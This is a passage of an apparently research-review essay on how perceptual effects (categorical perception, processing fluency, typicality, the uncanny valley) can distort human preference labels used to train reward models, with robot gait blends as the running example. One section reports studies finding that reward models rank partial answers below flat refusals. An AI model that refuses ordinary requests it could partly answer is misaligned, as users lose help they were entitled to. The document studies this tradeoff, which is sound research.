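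This guesswork improves accuracy when signals come from the categories, but six clips that a programmer has spaced evenly from walk to run do not. The 40% blend is not an ordinary walk distorted by noise, so shifting it towards the walk adds error instead of removing it. Asking annotators to concentrate may not help much, because they would be using a strategy that normally works.

### What people see in blended photographs

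Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, asked people how mixed a blended picture looks, to find out whether they would agree with the labels used in mixup. This method trains image classifiers on weighted averages of two photographs and averages the labels too, so a picture that is half horse and half ship is labelled "half horse, half ship". The researchers made their blends by averaging low-resolution photographs from ten categories of animals and vehicles, pixel by pixel.

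In one experiment, 70 people looked for the midpoint between two photographs. The researchers used 249 pairs and made 11 versions of each, in steps of 10 percentage points. Participants knew the two categories and chose the version they thought 100 other people would most likely see as an even mix. Forty-five participants stepped through the versions in order, and 25 saw them all at once in shuffled order.

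On average, people chose a midpoint close to the true 50% blend, but for 101 of the 249 pairs, at least one display method produced a midpoint 15 or more percentage points away from 50%. Only nine pairs were that far off with every method, so much of this variation may be noise or an effect of the display. When participants saw a pair a second time, their choice typically moved by 10 percentage points.

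In another experiment, 81 people judged 2,070 blends containing 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of one photograph. They again knew both categories, and used sliders to predict what mixture other people would see and how confident those people would be. The median answers formed a rough S-shape when plotted against the true mixture, changing slowly near the ends and quickly around the middle. Average confidence was 0.79 for the 10% and 90% blends, 0.72 for the 25% and 75% blends, and 0.63 for the 50% blends.

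The Bayesian account predicts the S-shape, but some individual pictures suggest a simpler cause. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one even blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. When a program averages pixels, a bold picture may hide a faint one, so the "50%" blend may not look like half of each. Collins and colleagues found that people were less confident when both original photographs were ambiguous, but ambiguity did not significantly predict how far their answers were from the true mixture. They didn't test whether people could tell neighbouring blends apart, so the S-shape alone can't establish categorical perception.

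A blend can look like something from neither of its source categories. Eight people saw 100 of the blends without knowing which categories had gone into them, and predicted what others would see. On average, they put 38.3% of the probability on categories that were in neither photograph. The sample is small, but the result suggests that identification curves with only two possible names can mislead. If half the viewers of a walk-run blend see a limp, an engineer who lets them answer only "walk" or "run" won't find out. The engineer would then believe that their preference labels compare a walk with a partial run, when they compare a walk with a limp.

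#### Training on the human answers

Collins and colleagues then trained image classifiers on 7,000 ordinary photographs plus the 2,070 blends, changing only the blends' labels. They measured how far the classifiers' predictions were from the range of labels that people give to ordinary photographs, so lower scores are better.

| Labels on the blends | Mismatch with people's labels |
|---|---|
| No blends in training | 2.02 |
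| True mixture, as in ordinary mixup | 1.65 |
| Mixture that people perceived | 1.78 |
| Perceived mixture, adjusted for confidence | 1.48 |

Labels based on the perceived mixture did slightly worse than mixup's own labels, although the margins of error overlapped. When Collins and colleagues adjusted the perceived-mixture labels for confidence, spreading a label more evenly over all ten categories when people were less sure of it, the adjusted labels did better than both. The researchers also fitted a curve to people's answers for each pair of categories and used it to relabel new blends throughout training. This version ignored confidence and scored about the same as ordinary mixup, at 1.16 against 1.15.

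The comparison is discouraging for forced choice, though it used classifiers rather than reward models. Confidence was the part of the human answers that helped, and an ordinary preference label doesn't record it.

### How much of the boundary comes from the task

Many speech researchers no longer believe that people hear only categories. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, reviews 50 years of work and concludes that categorical perception is an artefact of task demands. On this view, the ear passes on a largely continuous signal, and there is little strong evidence for even the weaker forms of the effect.

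Much of the criticism concerns memory. In the ABX test, listeners must remember A and B until they hear X. Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't force it!*, argue that the memory of a sound may fade faster than the memory of its name, so listeners rely on the names. They cite experiments in which longer pauses between the sounds made answers more categorical. In the least demanding task, listeners discriminated well within categories, and their scores were unrelated to the boundary. For colours, the boundary effect disappeared when people could see the colours at the same time.

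Eye movements also show that people register differences that don't appear in their answers. McMurray, Tanenhaus and Aslin (2002), in *Gradient effects of within-category phonetic variation on lexical access*, showed listeners four pictures and played a word, such as one between "beach" and "peach", whose first sound had a voice onset time between 0 and 40 milliseconds. As the sound got closer to the boundary, listeners looked more at the competing picture. Kutlu and colleagues point out that this happened even on trials where the listener then clicked on "beach".

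Brain recordings are consistent with this. Beach, Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, measured the magnetic fields from 24 adults' brains while they heard ten syllables between "ba" and "da". The recordings simultaneously carried information about each syllable's category and how ambiguous it was. Asking people to name the syllables made information about the individual sounds last longer, but didn't make the brain's response more categorical.

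A steep identification curve can therefore be misleading. Kutlu and colleagues imagine a listener who hears a sound as 60% "b" and always gives the more likely answer. This listener will say "b" every time, so the curve will look like a sharp step even though their perception is gradual. Kutlu and colleagues also describe a study of children aged 7 to 18 in which the older children had slightly steeper identification curves, but their eye movements showed more sensitivity to differences within a category.

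#### What is left for preference labels

The criticism is convincing as an account of hearing, but it is less reassuring for anyone collecting preference labels. A preference label is also a response to a task, and the reward model is trained on the label without any record of the graded impression behind it. If annotators forget the details of the first clip and remember only that it was "a walk", their labels will depend on the category boundary, no matter how much detail they saw in the movement.

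Some evidence also suggests that categories directly affect perception, in addition to filling gaps in memory. Lupyan, Thompson-Schill and Swingley (2010) found that people took longer to tell two different letters apart when the letters belonged to the same conceptual category, but only when the letters appeared one after the other. The effect also appeared with animal silhouettes. Lupyan and colleagues argue that category knowledge influenced perception itself, because a bias in the final decision should also have slowed people when the two items appeared together.

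These experiments agree that simultaneous display weakens or removes the effect, which matters more to engineers than the dispute does. Showing two clips side by side and in sync should therefore help, as should letting annotators replay them. But side-by-side clips probably won't reproduce the result with colours, because a viewer can take in two patches of colour at a glance, whereas they have to follow each gait over a whole stride and will often watch one robot and then the other.

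### Blends of gaits

The gait experiments show little sign of a strong boundary effect. Giese and Lappe found smooth naming curves, but these are only weak evidence against such an effect, because the researchers did not test whether people could tell neighbouring gaits apart.

Giese and colleagues provide better evidence with maps they drew from viewers' similarity judgments. If viewers exaggerated the difference between walking and running, the maps should show a gap between the two that the joints' actual paths don't have. The maps closely matched those paths, so the researchers conclude that people see body movement much as it physically is.

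How the gaits were shown also matters. In one experiment, all four walkers stayed on screen together until the viewer answered, which should keep category effects small. In another, the figures appeared one after the other and from different angles, so viewers had to remember the first gait while judging the second. Perceived distances still followed physical ones despite the added strain on memory.

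This is a good reason to expect a smaller distortion for gaits than for consonants. But the experiments used only seven gaits, spread over a triangle between walking, running and marching, so a narrow peak at a boundary could have fallen between them. The researchers also didn't ask the viewers to name the gaits, so we don't know where the viewers' boundaries lay. A proper test would use small steps from walk to run, and have the same people name the gaits, tell them apart and say which they prefer.

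### The predicted step in the learned reward

Suppose faster gaits are better for a delivery robot, and every extra 20% of run adds one point of true value. Annotators judge the gaits by their perceived positions, with the variances from the earlier example, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule. A reward model that fits their labels perfectly will learn the values in the right-hand column.

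| Run in the blend | True value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 3 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 5 | 5.0 |

Each step should add one point of reward, so 73% of annotators should choose the faster of two neighbouring gaits. But 87% choose the 60% blend over the 40% blend, which widens the reward gap across the category boundary to 1.9 points. Only 63% choose the 20% blend over the pure walk, which shrinks the gap between those two to about 0.6 points. More labels would not remove this distortion, because it is an artefact.

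The distortion is also easy to miss, because the gap between the pure walk and the pure run is still five points and the six gaits are in the right order. A test that compared only those two gaits, or checked only the ranking, would not reveal it.

An agent trained only on this reward would still learn to run, but the distortion matters when the agent must weigh the reward against a penalty, such as one for energy use. Suppose each extra 20% of run has a true value of one point and an energy penalty of 0.8 points. A full run is then still best. Under the learned reward, the last step adds less than 0.6 points, so the agent does better to stop at 80%. An agent that starts from a walk and improves by small changes may do worse. Its first step towards running also adds less than the penalty, so it may never reach the large reward on the other side of the boundary.

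The distortion would be larger if annotators judged gaits only by category label. Suppose the strength of their preference is proportional to how much more likely one gait seems to be a run than the other. The gap between the 40% and 60% blends then grows to 2.8 points, and the gap between the pure walk and the 20% blend shrinks to 0.1. Graded perception wouldn't prevent this, because annotators would be using the category to decide what to value. Instructions that ask for "a good run" could encourage them to judge this way.

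The prediction of flattened gaps depends on annotators choosing less consistently when a difference looks small, because they sometimes miss it or decide that it doesn't matter. Someone who can see that one walk is slightly faster than another, and always picks the faster one, will give the same answer within a category as across a boundary. The boundary may also be in different places for different annotators, in which case pooling their labels would spread the step over a wider range of blends.

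### When the reward should have a step

All of this assumes that true value changes evenly along the continuum, which is often false. For example, a series of clips might show a robot arm reaching past a person, with the hand one centimetre closer in each clip. Moving from five centimetres away to four makes little difference, but moving from one centimetre away to touching the person may matter a great deal. Annotators who are nearly indifferent between the first two clips but strongly prefer the near miss to the touch are giving valid labels. The reward model should learn the large gap between the near miss and the touch, not smooth it out.

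The boundary between walking and running could mark a real change in value. In a run, both feet leave the ground during each stride, and the landing may damage the robot's joints or spill what it is carrying. If this first happens in a blend that is 55% run, a sudden change in reward near that point could be correct. Preference labels alone can't show whether the difference is real or exaggerated, because both produce the same choices. Engineers would need separate evidence, such as measurements of landing forces.

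Because people can learn new categories in the laboratory, researchers could also teach two groups of annotators to divide the same gaits at different points, then collect preferences from both. If the step in preferences moved to the boundary each group had learned, it would come from the category, but if it stayed at 55% in both groups, it would more likely reflect something about the gait.

Even when a category boundary marks a real difference, such as that between contact and no contact, annotators can misplace it. From some camera angles, a hand that passes a centimetre in front of a sleeve appears to touch it. If annotators mistake a near miss like this for contact, the agent will learn to keep slightly too far away, which is usually harmless. If they mistake a light touch for a near miss, the reward model will place the boundary too late and score the touch as a safe pass.

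## How ease of classification and typicality affect liking

An annotator can see a blend accurately and still rate it lower because it is hard to name. Psychologists have found a similar effect with faces. People who had to decide whether a face was male or female before rating it found in-between faces less attractive, but people who didn't have to decide did not. If the same effect occurs in preference feedback, a seemingly harmless question such as "is this a walk or a run?" could change which clip an annotator prefers.

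### From effort to dislike

The proposed explanation is that a blend is hard to classify, the effort feels slightly unpleasant, and the person blames the blend for the feeling. Psychologists call the ease of perceiving or classifying something "processing fluency" and often measure it by response time.

*Ambiguous at the second sight* (Kaminska, Magnuski and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, which depends on properties such as clarity and contrast, from conceptual fluency, which depends on how easily a person can categorise the stimulus for the current task. A smeared clip from a world model should have low perceptual fluency whatever question the annotator has to answer, but a sharp clip of a halfway gait should have low conceptual fluency only if the annotator is trying to name the gait.

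How much people like a blend should therefore depend on how they are asked to classify it. A face halfway between male and female is hard to sort by gender but may be easy to sort by race, so only people sorting by gender should like it less.

### Faces between male and female

Owen, Halberstadt and colleagues (2016) tested this prediction in *Johnny Depp, Reconsidered*. They took ten pairs of photographs, each pair showing a man and a woman, and made a continuum of eleven faces from each pair. Eighty-one psychology students rated the attractiveness of all 110 faces on a nine-point scale. Before each rating, half of the students pressed a key to classify the face as male or female. The others pressed the space bar as soon as they saw a face.

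Students who classified the faces by gender took longer on the blends than on the originals. In the space-bar group, response times were unrelated to blending. Both groups gave higher ratings to faces that contained more of the woman's face, but in the classification group, ratings also dipped around the middle of the continuum.

To test for the dip, the researchers fitted curves with a squared term, which is positive when ratings dip in the middle. The term was 0.23 in the gender group (p < .05) and −0.04 in the space-bar group (p > .5). A significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. The interaction, which tests that difference directly, gave p = .06, just above the usual threshold of .05.

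Classifying a face also takes more attention than pressing the space bar, and people might dislike any mixed face that they examine closely. Owen and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 112 students and 100 faces, which varied from male to female and from Chinese to Caucasian in ten steps each. Some students classified each face by gender, some by race, and some not at all. Classifying by race and by gender took about the same time (1,145 and 1,119 milliseconds), so the two tasks probably demanded about as much attention as each other.

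Ratings of the gender blends dipped only in the gender group, where the squared term was 0.29 (p < .001). It was close to zero in the other two groups. The interaction was again just short of significance (p = .075). Two such results in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but they are still not conclusive.

Winkielman, Olszanowski and Gola (2015) provide firmer support in *Faces In-Between*. They blended angry and happy expressions and had 29 students classify each face either by emotion (angry or happy) or by gender (male or female). Only the students who classified emotions rated mixed expressions as less attractive and trustworthy, and this time the interaction was significant (p < .05). Another 33 people rated the faces without classifying them and did not rate the mixed expressions lower. This suggests that classifying emotions lowers the ratings of mixed expressions,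 rather than that classifying gender hides a drop that would occur anyway.

Another experiment, with 53 students, found the same pattern for trust. Students also rated the two happiest faces as more trustworthy when asked about emotion than when asked about gender. So asking people to classify may raise the ratings of clear cases and lower those of blends. Kaminska and colleagues note that people sometimes trust a happier but mixed face less than an angrier but clear one. If the same holds for robots, adding a little of a better gait to a worse one could lower its rating.

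### Is effort the cause?

Owen and colleagues used response time to check whether effort explained the dip. In their first study, blending no longer had a significant direct effect on attractiveness once they controlled for response time. In the second, response time explained part of the dip. But they measured response time without manipulating it, so something else could make a face both slow to classify and less attractive.

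Winkielman and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that people distrust mixed expressions because they can't read the person's intentions. They asked how clear each person's intentions were, and the emotion question made no difference to the answers.

Another of their experiments, however, suggests that ambiguity may produce a weak negative reaction even when nobody has to resolve it. They recorded activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling as 22 students looked at the faces. Between 2 and 3.5 seconds after a face appeared, the muscle was less active for mixed expressions than for pure ones, whichever question the students had to answer. The sample was small, though, and muscle activity was barely related to the trust ratings.

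Ryali and Yu (2018), in *Beauty-in-averageness and its contextual modulations*, explain the effect by how probable a face seems rather than by unpleasant effort. They propose that people like a face more when it is more probable given the faces they know. If x is the list of a face's features, liking rises with log p(x). In this account, people asked to classify a face attend only to the features that separate the categories, and they judge how probable the face is within their chosen category c, measured by log p(x | c).

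An invented example with gaits shows how this can reverse a preference. Suppose walks and runs differ in how much the body bounces, but have the same distribution on ten other features. Each feature follows a bell curve, so it lowers a gait's log probability by half the square of the gait's distance from average, in standard deviations. A walk and a run that are each one standard deviation from average on all ten shared features each lose 5 points of log probability. Blending them partly cancels these deviations, and if the deviations are unrelated, the blend loses only about 2.5 points on those features, a gain of about 2.5 over either original.

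Now suppose the halfway blend's bounce is two standard deviations from both a typical walk's and a typical run's. When the annotator doesn't have to name the gait, the blend scores about 1.3 points lower than a typical walk on bounce, because it could be either an unusual walk or an unusual run, but 1.2 points higher overall. When the annotator has to name the gait, they judge the blend as a walk or as a run and only bounce counts, so the blend scores 2 points lower.

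Ryali and Yu fitted a model of this kind to real faces and found that its predictions correlated with people's ratings in a gender-classification experiment. *From likely to likable* (2020) applies the idea to social liking of faces more generally.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Engineers could give annotators a simple rule, such as "if both feet leave the ground, call it a run". If people like blends less because they are hard to classify, the rule should reduce the dip in liking. If people like blends less because they are improbable, the rule may not help, because the blend is still an unusual run.

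### When people prefer the blend

Blends can also be more attractive than the originals. Langlois and Roggman (1990) averaged photographs of faces and found that people preferred the averages to the individual faces. In *The Ugliness-in-Averageness Effect*, Carr, Huber and colleagues (2017) note that this preference was clear only when the average contained eight or more faces. Other researchers have found a preference for averages of birds, cars, watches, voices and gestures.

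The usual explanation is that an average is typical. It lies near the middle of the examples people have seen, so it feels familiar even when it is new. An average of many walks should be a very typical walk, but a blend of a walk and a run may not be typical of either.

Whether a blend falls within one category or between two also depends on what the viewer is trying to do. In one experiment in Halberstadt and Winkielman (2013), *Easy on the eyes, or hard to categorize*, people learned faces from two invented families, the "Acks" and the "Blubs". Blends of same-race faces were normally more attractive than the individual faces. This advantage shrank or disappeared only when people first had to classify the blends by their "parents" and the classification was difficult. People had no earlier opinions about the invented families, so a classifying question can affect liking without an existing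 prejudice against mixtures.

The same researchers found a similar effect with race. According to the University of Otago, where Halberstadt works, people who only rated faces preferred mixed-race ones, but people who first had to classify each face as Chinese or Caucasian found the mixed-race faces relatively unattractive.

People can also like a blend less than the originals without being asked to classify it, if they know the originals well. In an experiment that Ryali and Yu describe, people in the Netherlands and New Zealand rated blends of celebrities who were famous in only one of the two countries. They preferred the blends to the original faces when they didn't know the celebrities, but preferred the originals when they did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Beauty in the Average or the Individual?* reports that the better people recognised the celebrities, the less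 attractive they found the blends.

Carr and colleagues produced this reversal by training people on new faces. People found blends more attractive than the original faces after weak learning, but preferred the originals after strong learning. Carr and colleagues propose that a weak memory of a face contains few details, so a blend matches it fairly well. A strong memory contains more details, which makes the differences noticeable and the blend feel less familiar. On this account, a blend of well-known faces loses its advantage over the originals but should still be at least as attractive as a blend of strangers.

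People tend to like a blend more when they treat it as another member of one category and know the originals only slightly. They tend to like it less when the task makes them choose between the originals' categories, or when they know the originals so well that they notice the mismatch unprompted. The increase in liking is less reliable than the decrease. Winkielman and colleagues found that gender blends received the highest ratings when people classified the faces by ethnicity, but Owen and colleagues found no such advantage in their control groups.

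Most annotators know human walking and running well, which is a reason to expect them to prefer either one to a halfway gait, even if they aren't asked to classify it. The effect may be small, since blending gaits did not clearly lower the naturalness ratings that Giese and Lappe collected. Few annotators know how a four-legged robot trots or paces, so a blend of those gaits might do better at first. After several hundred queries built from the same two clips, annotators would know both original gaits well, and their preference could reverse even though the robot's behaviour had not changed.

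### Typical walks look better

In *Aesthetic preferences for prototypical movements in human actions*, Chen, Pollick and Lu (2023) asked 50 people to rate how visually pleasing each of 80 walks was. The walks, shown as moving dots, came from recordings of 20 actors who each walked in a happy, a neutral, an angry and a sad way.

The researchers calculated typicality from the movements themselves. For each pair of walks, a program matched corresponding moments, allowing for differences in speed and rhythm, and measured how far apart the joints' paths were. A walk was more typical if its average distance from the other 79 was smaller. People rated more typical walks as more pleasing, with a correlation of 0.57.

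People also preferred walks that seemed to express positive emotion, but the correlation between typicality and liking was still 0.55 after the researchers removed the effect of perceived mood. Neutral walks were the most typical and the most pleasing, ahead of happy ones. A measure of typicality based on all 80 walks also predicted the ratings better than one that compared each walk only with others expressing the same emotion. People seem to have judged the walks against one general idea of walking rather than separate ideas of happy or sad walking.

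Another 50 people rated how natural each walk looked, with instructions that explained "natural" as common or usual. These ratings accounted for much of the link between typicality and visual appeal. When the researchers controlled for them, the slope fell from 0.57 to 0.18.

Chen and colleagues argue that typicality causes the preference, because people's opinions can't change a measurement of joint paths. This rules out the preference causing the typicality, but not other explanations. For example, typical walks may also be smoother, and viewers may be responding to that.

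The study also differs considerably from preference labelling for robots. It used recordings of real people rather than morphs, and viewers rated how good the movement looked, not whether it achieved anything. An annotator choosing which robot crosses a room more safely has more than appearance to consider. Still, appearance may influence the choice when the clip gives little information about safety.

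### What to expect from preference labels

If these findings carry over, asking "is this a walk or a run?" before each comparison should lower the blend's share of the votes. Suppose a walk and a blend have equal value, so annotators would otherwise split evenly. If the question lowers the blend's score by half a point, 62% will choose the walk. Dropping or changing the question should reveal this artefact.

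Less obvious prompts could have the same effect. For example, annotators may try to decide whether the blend is a walk at all if they are told to "choose the better walk" or if the interface displays the name of each gait. We can't estimate the size of this effect from the face experiments, because people rated one face at a time instead of choosing between two.

The question should lower the scores of blends most, and may raise those of clear walks and runs. A reward model learns only the gaps between scores, so lowering every score equally would do little harm. With uneven changes, the model would learn a dip in reward in the middle of the continuum that the quality of the behaviour doesn't justify, and an agent could get stuck on the walking side of the dip.

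The preference for typical movement leads to a broader prediction, which applies even when annotators have no trouble naming the behaviour. They should mark down behaviour that is unusual but effective. Imagine a four-legged robot that crosses loose gravel with its legs splayed. The splayed gait prevents falls and is worth one point more than an ordinary trot, so 73% of annotators should choose it. If its odd appearance costs it 1.5 points, only 38% will, and the agent will learn to trot. (A robot that looks human may also seem eerie, which is a separate problem.)

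Annotators sometimes have good reason to mark down unusual movement. People and animals tend to move in ways that suit their bodies, so an odd gait can signal injury or poor balance. If an annotator can't tell from a two-second clip whether a robot will fall, typicality may be a reasonable clue. It is a much worse clue when the robot feels no pain and its joints and weight differ from those of a person or animal. Showing annotators the whole crossing, including any falls, would give them better evidence.

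Training could make the bias last longer. An agent that learns from these labels will produce more ordinary gaits, so annotators will see fewer splayed ones and have less chance to get used to them. Carr and colleagues describe extensive evidence that people come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. A dislike that fades with repeated viewing was probably a reaction to novelty, not a judgment of how well the robot crosses gravel.

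### Answers between refusal and compliance

Language models also produce in-between behaviour. When a request might be harmful, a model can refuse, comply fully, or give general information without the dangerous details. If people disliked everything between two categories, they would dislike this partial answer.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested five kinds of answer with 480 people: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that offered related information, a partial answer and full compliance. Each participant imagined having a harmless or a malicious reason for each request, then rated the answer on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

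Participants liked full compliance best, even when they imagined a malicious reason for asking. The partial answer came second. Compared with full compliance, the partial answer lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

One explanation is that people recognise a partial answer as its own kind of reply, not as a failed refusal or a failed full answer. Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that people use vague but cooperative replies to be polite. The four-legged robot's crawl, halfway between trot and pace, is likewise a recognised gait. A reply that alternated sentences from a refusal and a full answer would be more like a blended face, and would probably make little sense.

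People can still find partial answers hard to classify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators sorted answers by whether the model had refused, and their agreement on "partial refusal" was only 48.57%. The fluency account therefore predicts that people would like partial answers less if the labelling form began with "did the model refuse?" Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked for ratings of compliance on a seven-point scale, which doesn't force a choice between two categories.

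*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, tested two models, one trained either to refuse or to comply and the other trained to help as far as safety allowed. Three to five people compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 requests. They found the second model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the first model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They gave both models similar safety ratings and favoured the second when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. This is only indirect evidence about partial answers, because the requests included harmless ones that either model could answer in full.

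Yuan and colleagues' training method multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a response in the middle can deserve the highest reward. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0 and 0.1, while a partial answer that scores 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.54. A reward model that scored the partial answer at about the average of the other two would badly undervalue it.

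Zheng and colleagues tested five existing reward models, plus a general language model acting as a judge, and found that they often ranked the partial answer below every kind of refusal. The nine language models in the study also used partial answers less often than other ways of refusing. The ranking doesn't show that annotators disliked partial answers because they were hard to classify. The people who labelled the training data may have had different instructions, or cared more about preventing harm than about how pleasant the answer was to receive.

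The high human ratings also need some caution because Zheng and colleagues designed the partial answers to sound cooperative but be vague, without saying that anything was missing. Some participants may have liked these answers because they accepted the limits, and others because they didn't notice them.

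## How people judge near-human and physically impossible behaviour

Synthetic clips can look wrong in ways that recordings seldom do. A figure may look almost human but slightly off, or it may do something physically impossible, such as walk through a table. Annotators will probably rate both lower. Sometimes the engineer wants them to, but sometimes they are objecting only to how the clip looks, and the reward model will be trained as if they had objected to the robot's behaviour.

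### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the robotics professor Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and suddenly seem unsettling. Mori drew liking as a curve that dips near its human end, and the dip is now known as the uncanny valley. The curve was a conjecture, not based on measurements. In Mori's examples, people feel little for an industrial robot, warm to a toy robot and find a lifelike prosthetic hand eerie. Mori also suggested that movement strengthens all these reactions.

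One explanation is ambiguity. Viewers can't easily decide whether the figure is a person or a machine, and they find the difficulty unpleasant, as in the fluency account of mixed faces. Another is a mismatch between more and less human features, as when realistic skin surrounds enlarged eyes or a lifelike body moves mechanically. Viewers may dislike such a figure even when they are quite sure it is a machine.

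The explanations differ on which blends annotators should dislike. Suppose an animator blends a person's walk with a robot's stiff one. If ambiguity is the problem, the least popular clip should be the one that is hardest to call human or robotic. If mismatch is the problem, an even blend of the whole body may look fine, while a figure with a person's leg movements and a robot's arm movements looks wrong.

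In *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) selected 17 studies from 550 search results and counted how many supported each hypothesis.

| Claim | Studies in support |
|---|---|
| People like almost-human figures least, however the figures are made | 1 of 8 |
| People like figures more as they become more humanlike | 7 of 9 |
| People dislike figures that are hard to classify as human or artificial | 0 of 2 |
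| People dislike figures that mix realistic and artificial features | 4 of 4 |
| People dislike unusual features more on realistic figures | 3 of 4 |

The counts favour mismatch over ambiguity, but they are small and cover only statistical significance, not effect size. There is even less evidence about movement. Kätsyri and colleagues found two usable studies that varied how humanlike a movement was, and in both, people preferred the more humanlike movement. As far as the reviewers knew, nobody had tested whether lifelike looks clash with mechanical motion, the mismatch that matters most for robots. In *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley*, Burleigh and Schoenherr (2015) describe a possible explanation for such a clash, in which a human appearance leads viewers to expect human movement and they react badly when the movement isn't human.

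### Disliking the face or the blending

The score of 0 out of 2 for ambiguity excludes a 2013 study by Yamada and colleagues that found the opposite. They blended photographs of people with cartoon or stuffed-toy faces. According to *Is it the real deal?* (de Borst and de Gelder, 2015), people were slowest to classify the most ambiguous blends and also liked them less. The same happened with dogs, but not with blends of two people or of a man and a woman.

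Kätsyri and colleagues excluded this result because the blending itself may have caused it. The original faces were very dissimilar, and the study's researchers had not masked the hair. Blending such pictures can leave double outlines and blur, which are worst near the middle of the continuum. Two participants said they had judged the images by whether they could see these artefacts. Annotators who dislike a halfway gait may likewise be reacting to artefacts, because the halfway clip is usually the most heavily processed.

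Sasaki, Ihaya and Yamada (2017), in *Avoidance of Novelty Contributes to the Uncanny Valley*, tried to answer the objection. They covered the hair and facial outline with a mask and had 722 people online rate blends of a cartoon face and a human one. Another 511 people rated blends of a doll and a human. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they react to possible threats. People with higher scores rated the hard-to-classify faces as eerier than people with lower scores did, but this was not true of the easy-to-classify faces.

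This is what the ambiguity explanation predicts if people treat something they can't classify as a possible threat. But the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.09, so the trait accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the hard-to-classify faces had much larger eyes than real people have, so mismatch could explain the eeriness too. They suspect that many opposing studies started from an already eerie image, which would move the eeriest point away from the most ambiguous one.

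Cheetham, Suter and Jancke (2014), in *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley*, found no dip in familiarity. They blended eight computer-generated faces with eight closely matched human ones, masking everything outside the face. Forty-nine people rated the blends from 1 (very strange) to 5 (very familiar). Clearly artificial faces averaged 1.9, the most ambiguous ones 3.0 and clearly human ones 3.7.

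The same people also did the ABX discrimination test on these faces. Those who did worse on ambiguous faces rated these faces as more familiar (the correlation between discrimination and familiarity was −0.49). So difficulty in telling faces apart went with a more positive reaction, the reverse of what Cheetham and colleagues took Mori's hypothesis to predict. This is limited evidence against the ambiguity explanation, because telling two faces apart is a different task from deciding whether one face is human. The correlation is also across people rather than across faces, so it may arise because people who can't see small differences between faces also fail to notice what is wrong with them.

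In a later experiment, Cheetham, Wu and colleagues (2015, *Arousal, valence, and the uncanny valley*) recorded activity in the brain and in the muscle used for frowning while 27 people looked at similar blends. Neither these recordings nor the participants' own ratings showed an especially negative reaction to ambiguous faces.

### Small faults in familiar things

More recent work treats uncanniness as a reaction to small departures from a familiar pattern. In *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*, Diel and Lewis (2022) showed 66 British and German participants photographs of ten celebrities, five famous in each country. The researchers moved the eyes apart and the mouth down in four steps. Faces seemed more uncanny as the distortion grew, and the increase was larger for celebrities the participants knew. In another experiment,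 the increase was also larger for realistic faces.

None of these faces lay between two categories, so Diel and Lewis argue that ambiguity is an unlikely cause. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* reports that expertise also makes deviating examples more uncanny. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) compared nine kinds of theory using ratings from 136 people. The two best each predicted eight of the nine significant effects. One concerns how people process the arrangement of features, and the other is that unusual features are worse on more human figures.

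Categories may still affect how eerie something looks. Burleigh and Schoenherr taught people to sort computer-generated creatures into two categories and varied how often each example appeared. How eerie people later found the creatures depended on this frequency, but the learned categories also seemed to influence it.

The wider dispute remains open. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, included 72 of 468 studies and reported no consensus on theory or methods. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2024), who pooled 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies, also call the earlier findings inconclusive. *Will you accept a virtual human as a friend?*, from 2025, repeats the mismatch explanation, and *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism*, from 2026, still describes the valley's border as unclear.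 The mismatch explanation has the better evidence, but most of it comes from still faces and none from choices between robots doing a task.

If realism makes people stricter about small faults, annotators should judge the same gait more harshly on a lifelike body than on a stick figure. Suppose a walk beats a halfway blend by half a point when stick figures perform both, with 62% of annotators choosing the walk, and by 1.5 points when realistic human figures do, with 82% choosing it. The joints move identically in both versions, so the extra point comes from the figures' appearance. That point is an artefact if the robot will be bare metal, but it may be a valid reason to choose the walk if the robot will have realistic skin and work among people.

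Telling annotators to ignore a figure's appearance may not help, because they may react to it before the figure moves. In Yam, Gong and Xu (2024), *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, 41 people rated human-robot faces after seeing them for either 50 milliseconds or three seconds, and the uncanny valley effect was similar at both durations.

### Sliding feet, wrong falls and vanishing objects

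Physically impossible clips raise a different problem, because the viewer may recognise the robot and still know that what it is doing can't happen. For *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) used four video generators to produce 439 short clips of robots doing tasks such as pouring and wiping. Annotators found a physical fault in 333 of them. The faults included objects sliding when they should grip, falling incorrectly or passing through each other, and two-thirds of the faulty clips had more than one type.

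People often miss physical faults in generated clips. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) showed 16 untrained viewers equal numbers of real clips and generated clips that the researchers had checked for clear faults. The viewers gave more than 12,000 answers on whether each clip looked physically realistic.

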